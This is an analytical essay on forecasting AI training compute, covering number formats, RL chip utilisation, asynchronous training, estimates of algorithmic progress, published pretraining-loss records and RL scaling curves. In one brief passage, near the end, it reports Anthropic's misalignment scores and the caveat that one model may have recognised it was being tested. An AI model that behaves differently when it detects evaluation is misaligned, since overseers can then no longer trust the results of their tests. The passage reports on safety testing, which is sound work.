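BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplication circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip, and the memory can deliver more numbers per second. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so FP4 systems group numbers into small blocks and give each block a shared scale.

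The table gives approximate peak speeds in 10¹⁵ operations per second and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) in 10¹² bytes per second.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2 | Not supported | 3.35 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 22 |

A FLOP count means little without its number format, because the format affects both how much faster a new chip is and how precise each operation is. Rubin has 3.5 times the GB200's speed in FP8 and FP4 but only 1.6 times its speed in BF16. An FP8 multiplication also rounds its result more coarsely than a BF16 one, and over a long training run the rounding can wipe out small adjustments to the parameters.

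Published trends differ in how they account for number formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures every chip in FP32, a 32-bit format. That keeps the comparison consistent over decades, but an H100 is about 15 times faster in BF16 than in ordinary FP32 arithmetic, so the series is a poor measure of performance in AI training. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so an FP8 operation counts as half a BF16 one.

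Even that correction can mislead when a chip's gains are limited to one number format. By Epoch AI's measure, a GB300 offers 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 1.76 for the GB200. The GB300's advantage over the GB200 appears to come entirely from FP4, where it is 1.5 times faster. A company that trains in BF16 therefore gets only 2.33 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.55 times the H100's performance per dollar, which makes the GB300 slightly worse value than the GB200, apart from its larger memory.

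Number formats also make it easy to count a gain twice. Suppose a company moves its training from BF16 to FP8, reaches the same score and pays half as much. A forecaster could double the peak FLOP per dollar, since the chips now run at their FP8 speed, or treat FP8 training as a better method and double the algorithmic multiplier. A forecast that does both counts a twofold saving as fourfold.

The same mistake can occur with utilisation figures. DeepSeek pretrained V3 mostly in FP8. Its published chip-hours imply that the chips ran at about 33% of their BF16 peak, or 17% of their FP8 peak. Multiplying the 33% by the FP8 peak would double the compute estimate. The simplest safeguard is to always measure utilisation against the BF16 peak and multiply it by that same peak, so that faster formats count as higher utilisation.

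### Why chips run slowly in RL

In pretraining, a chip processes thousands of tokens of existing text at once, so it can use each parameter many times after reading it from memory. During generation, the model must finish one token before starting the next. When generating a single attempt, the chip reads every active parameter for each token and uses it for 2 FLOP. A BF16 parameter is 2 bytes, so the chip performs 1 FLOP per byte read. An H100 can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so it would run at about 0.3% of its peak.

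Generating many attempts together helps, because the chip then uses each parameter for all of them. But the chip must also read a separate cache for each attempt, which stores intermediate results for all its earlier tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 330,000 bytes per token. To generate the next token after 10,000 tokens, the chip reads 3.3 billion bytes of cache and performs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP with the parameters, or 43 FLOP per byte. Its utilisation therefore can't exceed about 15%, however many attempts it generates together.

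Models with smaller caches do better, such as V3, whose cache takes only about 70,000 bytes per token. Lower precision also helps if the company stores the parameters and cache that way, because the chip then reads fewer bytes. When memory is the limit, bandwidth is a better guide to a new chip's value than peak speed. By bandwidth, Rubin is worth about 2.75 GB200s, whichever format the company uses.

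*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes several other causes of low utilisation. Some attempts finish long before others, and it is hard to spread them evenly across chips. If the average attempt has 8,000 tokens, the longest has 32,000, and no new attempt starts until all have finished, three quarters of the slots are empty on average.

After each update, the company also has to copy the new parameters to every group of chips that generates attempts. For a model with 100 billion parameters in BF16, each copy is 200 billion bytes.

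Tools and test environments add further delays. Most environments run on separate servers without AI chips, and the model has to wait while a program compiles or a web page loads. The chip can work on other attempts in the meantime, but only if its memory has room for their caches and those of the waiting attempts.

### What this does to utilisation

An invented example shows how much slow generation matters. Of the basic 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, 2 go to generation and 6 to updating the model. Suppose chips reach 5% of their peak in generation and 40% in updates. The time for each part is proportional to its operations divided by its utilisation:

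- generation: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units
- updates: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 units

Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but takes 40 of the 55 units of time, or 73%. Overall utilisation is 8 ÷ 55, or about 15%. Doubling the speed of generation would cut the total to 35 units and raise utilisation to 23%, while doubling the speed of updates would raise it only to 17%.

Discarding attempts lowers utilisation further, because it removes some of the updating, which is the efficient part of the work. If the company drops half of its attempts before updating, it performs 5 FLOP in 47.5 units of time, and utilisation falls to about 11%.

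Real runs have used their hardware less efficiently than this. R1-Zero's RL took about 101,000 chip-hours and roughly 10²² FLOP, which is about 3% of what the chips could have delivered at their BF16 peak. If its updates had run as efficiently as V3's pretraining, they would have taken about 6,000 of those hours, leaving about 94% of the time for generation and waiting. At half that efficiency, the updates would still have left almost 90%. DeepSeek's RL therefore probably spent a larger share of its time on generation than the invented example does.

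*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides a second check. It describes training a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 chip-hours on GB200s. If every batch had the standard 768 attempts and every attempt ran to the standard maximum of 16,384 tokens, the basic count would give 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.7% of the chips' BF16 peak over those hours. The largest batches and longest attempts in the paper would raise that share to about 4%.

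Both figures probably understate what the leading companies achieve. R1-Zero was an early run, and Khatri and colleagues trained a small model to study learning, not to maximize speed. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on RL has a strong reason to fix the delays. Still, both figures fall below the 5% to 20% that Epoch AI assumed for RL.

The formula needs the average over the whole final run. If RL performs a third of the operations at 15% utilisation and pretraining performs the rest at 40%, the average is

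1 ÷ (0.33 ÷ 0.15 + 0.67 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 25%

RL then takes nearly 60% of the chip time. If RL's share of operations rose to 60%, average utilisation would fall to about 20%, so the same budget would buy a fifth fewer operations. A forecaster who raises the RL share without lowering utilisation will overestimate the compute.

### Asynchronous training

The main remedy for waiting is asynchronous training, in which one group of chips generates attempts while another updates the model.

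Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the more common one, the generating chips complete a large batch of attempts, then the training chips split the batch into up to eight parts and update the model once on each. By the eighth update, the model is learning from attempts by a version seven updates older. Chips can still sit idle while waiting for a batch to finish.

The newer method, PipelineRL, never stops generating. As soon as the training chips finish an update, they send the new parameters to the generating chips, which use them to continue their half-finished attempts. A single attempt can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. The generating chips also keep the old cache, although the new parameters would have produced slightly different values. The training chips pause if they get too many updates ahead, which limits how stale the data becomes.

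Both methods approached a similar maximum score, but PipelineRL needed less compute to get there because its chips spent less time idle. Khatri and colleagues tried several limits on staleness and found that a limit of eight updates worked best. Microsoft AI used the same limit. Moderately stale data therefore seems to do little harm, at least in mathematics with attempts of up to 16,384 tokens. This may not be true for attempts that last for hours.

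Stale data also needs a correction. The algorithm weights each token's update by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability when it was generated. This correction is sensitive to tiny errors, and the generating and training chips compute slightly different probabilities even for identical parameters because they run different software.

Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by computing the model's last layer in FP32 during both generation and training. This raised the asymptote, the fraction of test problems the model would solve with unlimited compute, from 0.52 to 0.61. The layer is slower to compute in FP32, but using the fastest format everywhere can lower the performance a model eventually reaches.

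### Counting each gain once

The cost of reaching a given score is the number of operations required, divided by peak FLOP per dollar and by utilisation. Any saving must come from one of these three quantities, so a forecaster can attribute it to whichever one changed.

| Change | Where to count it |
|---|---|
| A new chip performs more operations for the same hourly price | Peak FLOP per dollar |
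| A company generates attempts at night on chips that serve customers by day | Peak FLOP per dollar, as a lower price |
| FP8 makes the same operations faster | Utilisation, if the forecast uses BF16 peaks |
| Asynchronous training keeps chips busy | Utilisation |
| Stale or imprecise data means the model needs more attempts | Algorithmic multiplier, as a loss |
| A better learning rule needs fewer attempts | Algorithmic multiplier |

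Some changes belong in two rows. Suppose asynchronous training raises utilisation from 15% to 23%, but the model needs 10% more attempts because some are stale. The run performs operations about 1.53 times as fast but needs 1.1 times as many, so the net speedup is about 1.4 times. A forecaster would enter 23% for utilisation and divide the algorithmic multiplier by 1.1.

Published results often give only the combined gain from better learning and better hardware use. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in chip-hours, so a method looks more efficient in their results whether it learns more from each attempt or leaves chips idle less often. The gain they found for PipelineRL over the older method comes mostly from less idle time. Including that gain in the algorithmic multiplier while also assuming higher utilisation would count it twice.

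Falling prices for AI output raise the same problem on a larger scale. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributed the fall to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Using the whole factor as an algorithmic multiplier and then adding 49% a year for hardware would count hardware improvements twice. After five years, that mistake alone would inflate the forecast about sevenfold. Output prices can also fall while hardware gets more expensive. According to Kress, the price per token dropped by nearly 60% between May and November 2026, when chip rents were rising.

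### What to enter in the formula

A reasonable central estimate for late 2026 is 2 × 10¹⁸ peak BF16 FLOP per dollar. A company that rents at current market prices may get 1.3 × 10¹⁸, and one that owns recent chips or signed good contracts early may get 4 × 10¹⁸.

RL utilisation is less certain than pretraining utilisation. A central estimate for a leading company is 10% to 15%, which assumes that it has fixed much of the waste in the published runs. The plausible range is about 3% to 20%. If RL accounts for a third of the operations and pretraining runs at 40% utilisation, this range implies that the average for the whole run could be from 8% to 30%.

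When a company discloses RL's share of chip time, as with Grok 4, converting it to a share of operations also depends on utilisation. If pretraining runs at 40% of peak and RL takes half the chip time, RL accounts for 27% of the operations at 15% utilisation but only 7% at 3%. In such cases it is safer to skip the share of operations and multiply the money spent on RL chip time by peak FLOP per dollar and RL utilisation. RL compute is then proportional to RL utilisation, so a forecaster who assumes 15% when the true figure is 3% overestimates RL compute fivefold.

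## Estimating algorithmic progress

The last factor in the formula is the algorithmic multiplier, which converts physical compute into effective compute. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it by comparing what older and newer methods achieve, and their estimates depend on what they hold fixed. Published rates range from about twofold to thirteenfold a year. Over three years, these compound to multipliers of 8 and about 2,200.

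### Fitting a trend to many models

Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law with a time term to about 230 language models and found a doubling time of eight months, or roughly threefold progress a year. Their data end in 2023, before companies used much RL, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

The method treats algorithmic progress as a residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the way economists estimate productivity. They subtract the growth that labour and capital explain from the growth in output, and credit the rest to better technology. Anything else that changed over the same years also ends up in the residual. If the models with the most compute also tended to have the newest methods, a statistical fit cannot easily separate the effects of compute and methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic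 Progress in AI*, cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the estimated total tenfold. Over nearly a decade, that would lower the yearly rate only from 2.8-fold to about 2.2-fold.

### Testing innovations one at a time

A fitted trend also doesn't identify which innovations produced the gain. To investigate this, Gundlach and colleagues took a small, modern Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones, such as an earlier method of encoding each token's position in the text. They measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. A component's multiplier is the compute needed with the older component divided by the compute needed with the newer one.

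Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a total of 21.7, but the combined improvement was only 7.9, so a forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers can easily overestimate the total. The team could not test mixtures of experts (also called sparse models), better data or better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) this way, so they took estimates from other papers. Even with those included, the total was below 100, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

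Gundlach and colleagues then looked for gains that grow with scale. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended the two trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

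Another factor of 3.7 came from correcting how companies divided compute between parameters and data. The earlier rule, from a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, put too little into data, and the resulting inefficiency grew with compute budgets. The remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. All the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the logarithm of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

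The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The gap between LSTMs and Transformers widened within the range tested, but the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating over several orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the extrapolation suggests.

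We also learn little from experiments on network components about the effect of better data, which may matter more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on various combinations of the public recipes and text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. They judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text is a poor way to compare models trained on different data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, with recipes alone contributing only about 1.2-fold.

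This split matters for RL because environments play roughly the role that text collections play in pretraining. Redwood Research prefers to treat environments as something a company buys, rather than as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who follows that convention shouldn't apply to RL a pretraining rate of algorithmic progress that includes gains from better data.

### Why one multiplier cannot serve every budget

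A little algebra explains how a gain can depend on scale. Suppose that the loss above the irreducible minimum falls as compute to the power −a with an old method and to the power −b with a new one. A budget of B with the new method then matches a budget proportional to B^(b/a) with the old one, so

**multiplier ∝ B^(b/a − 1)**

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every budget. If a is 0.10 and b is 0.13, the multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in the budget. The table combines a method whose multiplier grows this way with a second improvement that always halves the compute needed. All the numbers are invented.

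| Budget in FLOP | Gain that depends on scale | Gain that does not | Combined multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10²³ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 10²⁴ | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 10²⁵ | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 10²⁶ | 24 | 2 | 48 |

A university team that tests both improvements at 10²² FLOP would correctly report a threefold gain, and a company that tests them at 10²⁶ FLOP would correctly report a 48-fold gain. But a forecaster who applied the company's figure to an RL run of 10²⁴ FLOP would overestimate the run's effective compute fourfold.

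Measured progress can also continue after discovery stops. If the company in this example increases its budget tenfold every year and invents nothing new, its multiplier relative to the old methods still doubles each year. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever larger sparse Transformers appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A forecaster therefore has to specify the method used for comparison as well as the base year.

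The multiplier therefore depends on the budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. In that case, a company that suddenly found several better algorithms would have to wait for more chips to get their full benefit. The dependence is probably weaker for real algorithms, but a forecast with a smaller budget should still use a smaller multiplier.

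### How companies probably measure progress

Companies may avoid much of this problem by comparing new methods with recent ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses at how they do this and works through an example with invented numbers.

Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed to match the new model. If they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from this kind of calculation.

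Davidson asks whether AI that automates research could improve rapidly without more hardware. New methods would then not get a larger compute budget, so the fair test is to run the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain is 2.5-fold. Only a little of the 3.3-fold gain came from the larger budget, because budgets grow far less in one year than they did between 2012 and 2023. Davidson concludes that dependence on scale only slightly weakens the case for rapid improvement without more hardware.

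Most RL forecasts assume that budgets will keep growing. For them, 3.3 is the more useful number, because it measures the gain at the budget the company used. The 2.5 fits scenarios in which compute stops growing, for example because of a chip shortage. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is small for one year, but over five years it compounds to a factor of about four. No company has published the data needed to tell which adjustment is right, and Davidson asks companies to publish it.

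### Counting the gain from sparse models once

Drawing on other papers, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that sparse models reduce the compute needed by about a factor of two. This gain can enter a forecast in two places, because sparsity reduces the number of active parameters and improves the result per FLOP.

Suppose a company has 10²⁵ FLOP for RL and a dense model, one that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for every token. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, the budget is enough for 625 million attempts. If the company switches to a sparse model that performs equally well with 50 billion active parameters, the same budget is enough for 1.25 billion attempts.

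A forecaster can record this as twice as many attempts or as an algorithmic multiplier of 2, which gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Dividing that effective compute by the sparse model's FLOP per attempt gives 2.5 billion attempts, twice the true number. Effective compute is expressed in terms of the base-year method, so converting it to attempts requires the base-year model's FLOP per attempt.

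### Tracking the price of a fixed score

Prices are easier to observe than training methods. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of reaching a particular score can fall much faster. Answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a fall of more than 80-fold a year.

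Cheaper chips and competition explain part of this, as in *The Price of Progress*. Engineers also find ways to serve the same model more cheaply, and a newer model may need fewer tokens to reach an answer. Dividing the 13 by the long-run hardware trend of 1.49 leaves about 8.7, which still includes the effects of all the other causes.

Prices also reflect the cost of running a model, while forecasting RL requires knowing how much compute it takes to train one. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company replaces a model with one that is half the size and trains it on three times as many tokens to reach the same score. The price of an answer falls by about half, but training takes 1.5 times as much compute. A small model can also learn from the output of a much larger one, and its price then doesn't reflect the compute used to train the larger model.

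Cheaper generation makes RL attempts cheaper because the model has to generate each attempt. But the formula already counts most of that saving through model size and utilisation, so including it in the algorithmic multiplier would largely double-count it. The same problem applies to savings from FP8 and FP4. The 13-fold rate is therefore best treated as a loose upper limit for the algorithmic multiplier.

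### What the loss records show

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave forecasters a new kind of evidence, the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. (The loss is the logarithm of perplexity.) Pachocki argued that companies should use this measure to set shared safety standards. Kaplan responded in December with the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models.

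The table shows part of both records, as reported by 机器之心 and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Not given |
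| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not given |
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | Not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 | Not given |
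| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's losses fell slowly for years and then much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

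Converting loss into effective compute requires a scaling law, and the result depends heavily on the irreducible loss, which outsiders don't know. A sevenfold acceleration in loss is therefore not the same as a sevenfold increase in the algorithmic multiplier. The table below shows results for three invented values of the irreducible loss, assuming that the rest of the loss is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.1, which is close to the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers.

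| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute, GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Average growth per year, GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 91-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 0.6 | 700-fold | 9-fold |

These figures include growth in physical compute as well as better algorithms. If physical compute had grown fourfold a year and algorithms had improved threefold a year, effective compute would have grown twelvefold a year, more than any average in the table. So over the whole four years, the growth in OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining doesn't look unusually fast. Under the middle assumption, effective compute grew less than twofold a year during the slow period and about 180-fold a year during the fast one.

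That pattern fits an explanation by the online commentator gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. gw notes that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated improvements and spare compute in a few quick steps. gw isn't certain this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

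Measurement problems could account for some of the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the researcher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one fits more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress in the early years. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole break is an artefact.

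The test text also comes only from OpenAI's own code, so a company that trains on more code could improve on it faster than on other text. Capability indices sped up much less than the loss did. METR suggested in December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported. Loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token of a given text, while a benchmark score also depends on what the model does with the tokens it writes. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

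Anthropic's record supports the idea that the sharp break is specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by 0.02 to 0.03 a year until Fable 5.2 that autumn. Only the unreleased models show a clear acceleration, with loss falling from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year. Three models over three months are too few to establish a new trend. But even a steady fall in loss is impressive, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of effective compute.

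Loss will become a less reliable measure if companies adopt limits based on it. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) at the end of pretraining. The developer could also move some next-token prediction into the RL stage. Forecasters would then underestimate pretraining progress and overestimate the RL share.

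### Do these rates apply to RL?

Loss does not reflect most of the effect of RL, as the three Claude Sonnet models in the table show. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A forecaster who looked only at loss would conclude that OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, although o3 scores 22 points higher.

Those 22 points don't measure progress in RL algorithms either, because o3 used more RL compute than o1 and both models write long reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that the effects of greater use of RL, reasoning tokens and additional compute for answering are hard to separate because all three arrived within a few months. Epoch AI has also estimated that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though at a higher cost per answer. That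 was a single jump, so it is weak evidence of the yearly rate of progress since then.

Progress also depends on the task. Three of the four measures Epoch AI examined accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL may not have focused on this kind of work. An RL multiplier measured on ordinary programming tasks could therefore be too high for unfamiliar ones.

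Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two stages using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% range 35% to 75%). So perhaps half of the progress came from outside pretraining, but this half includes growth in RL compute, better environments and longer reasoning, as well as better RL methods. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

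Better pretraining can also make RL more productive. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and solves it 1% of the time, only about 15% of the groups contain a success, and the algorithm learns nothing from the others. If better pretraining raises the success rate to 10%, about 81% of the groups contain both successes and failures. The same number of attempts then produces more than five times as many useful groups, although this advantage shrinks as problems become too easy.

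Shen and colleagues found such an effect in chess, where models with more pretraining improved faster during RL. Anthropic found some related evidence about behaviour when it scored four recent models for misaligned conduct after post-training. The scores improved steadily from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 may have been better at recognising that it was being tested.

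In the formula, this interaction raises the RL multiplier, because each FLOP of RL achieves more. But some of the gain may come from a larger pretraining budget rather than better methods. A forecaster who treats progress in pretraining and RL as two independent multipliers could count that gain twice.

For RL, a threefold efficiency gain per year seems a reasonable starting point, with a range of 1.5 to 10. A crude comparison covering both stages of training gives this some support. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, while most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶. A fivefold saving within a year and a half is about threefold a year. The true rate could be higher, since the Claude models were better and 10²⁶ is only an upper limit on their compute. It could also be lower, since xAI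 may have used its compute less efficiently than Anthropic, and some of the Claude models may have learned from larger ones.

After three years, the multiplier reaches 27 at threefold growth a year, about 3.4 at 1.5-fold, and 1,000 at tenfold. The central rate of threefold comes mostly from pretraining, so forecasters should give more weight to measurements of RL itself where they exist.

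## Measuring what extra reinforcement learning compute buys

Researchers measure RL directly by plotting a model's score against the compute used in its RL training. Comparing the curves for two methods shows how much less compute the better method needs to reach the same score, which gives an algorithmic multiplier for RL itself. A single curve shows how much capability more compute will produce, which the formula does not estimate.

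### The S-shaped curve

In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues, whose tests of asynchronous training appeared above, published a large set of these curves. They describe each one with the same equation:

**score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)**

- The score is the fraction of test problems that the model solves, averaged over several attempts at each.
- C is the RL compute so far, in chip-hours.
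- R₀ is the score before RL begins.
- A is the asymptote, the score that the curve approaches but never passes.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

The score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 16 times as much if B is 1 and 4 times if B is 2.

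Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law instead. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of their longest run, it predicted an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. The run levelled off near 0.65, close to the S-curve's prediction of 0.645. When they left out more of the early training, the power law's asymptote fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed the same.

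### How well early training predicted the rest

The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times.

The researchers first tested single changes to a standard method in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested each choice by removing it in a 16,000-chip-hour run. In these 16,000-hour runs, they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 hours and predicted the rest. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and predicted the score at 100,000. For a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, they fitted it to the first 16,000 hours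 and predicted the score at 45,000. The predictions were close in all cases. Three repeats of the same run gave asymptotes that differed by at most 0.015 from the typical value, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

This test was easier than it sounds. According to the fitted curve, the model in the longest run had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and would reach 98% after 100,000, which left at most three percentage points to predict. The study is good evidence that a stable run levels off where the fitted curve predicts, but weaker evidence that a forecaster could predict the plateau from the steep part of the curve.

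The longest run also used at most a few times 10²² FLOP, hundreds of times less than an RL stage of 10²⁵ FLOP. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), an article in a newsletter on AI training, describes the curves mainly as a way to choose which method to run for longer. Companies, by contrast, use pretraining scaling laws to set model and dataset size before a run they can't afford to repeat. The article adds that the study shows neither how the curves change with different training problems nor which pretrained model to start from.

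### What raised the asymptote

The table gives the fitted values for several versions of ScaleRL.

| Version | Asymptote (A) | Chip-hours to half the gain (Cmid) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,500 | 1.92 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,900 | 1.70 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,300 | 1.89 |
| 32 attempts per problem instead of 16, same batch size | 0.595 | 2,900 | 2.07 |
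| Model with 17 billion active parameters | 0.710 | 4,200 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer attempts both slowed early learning and raised the asymptote. A company that compared them with the standard version after 5,000 chip-hours would pick the standard version and end up with a worse model.

Two newer learning rules reached a much higher asymptote than DAPO, a widely used older one. Computing the model's last layer more precisely also raised the asymptote, as described above. Changes to how the algorithm averages and rescales rewards mostly affected the speed of learning, if they had any effect.

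But these effects depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues took the more precise layer or the newer learning rule out of the finished recipe, the asymptote stayed within 0.02 of its old value, and the main loss was speed. The improvements evidently overlap, as the components of the Transformer did in pretraining, so a forecaster shouldn't add up gains in the asymptote from separate experiments. (The more precise layer still helped the larger model, which is a good reason to keep it.)

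### From two curves to a multiplier

Solving the equation for compute gives the chip-hours needed to reach a target score s:

**C = Cmid × ((s − R₀) / (A − s))^(1/B)**

The multiplier at that score is the old recipe's compute divided by the new recipe's compute. Suppose two recipes both start at 0.2, with B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 chip-hours, and differ only in their asymptotes, which are 0.6 for the old recipe and 0.7 for the new one.

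| Target score | Old recipe (chip-hours) | New recipe (chip-hours) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3,300 | 2,500 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 2 |
| 0.58 | 190,000 | 32,000 | 6 |
| 0.59 | 390,000 | 35,000 | 11 |
| 0.60 | Never | 40,000 | None |

The new recipe needs half as much compute as the old one to reach 0.5 and about a sixth as much to reach 0.58. The old recipe can't reach 0.6 with any amount of compute, so no multiplier exists at or above that level. Effective compute, the amount the old recipe would have needed, is also undefined there. A forecaster can instead use physical compute directly with the new recipe's curve.

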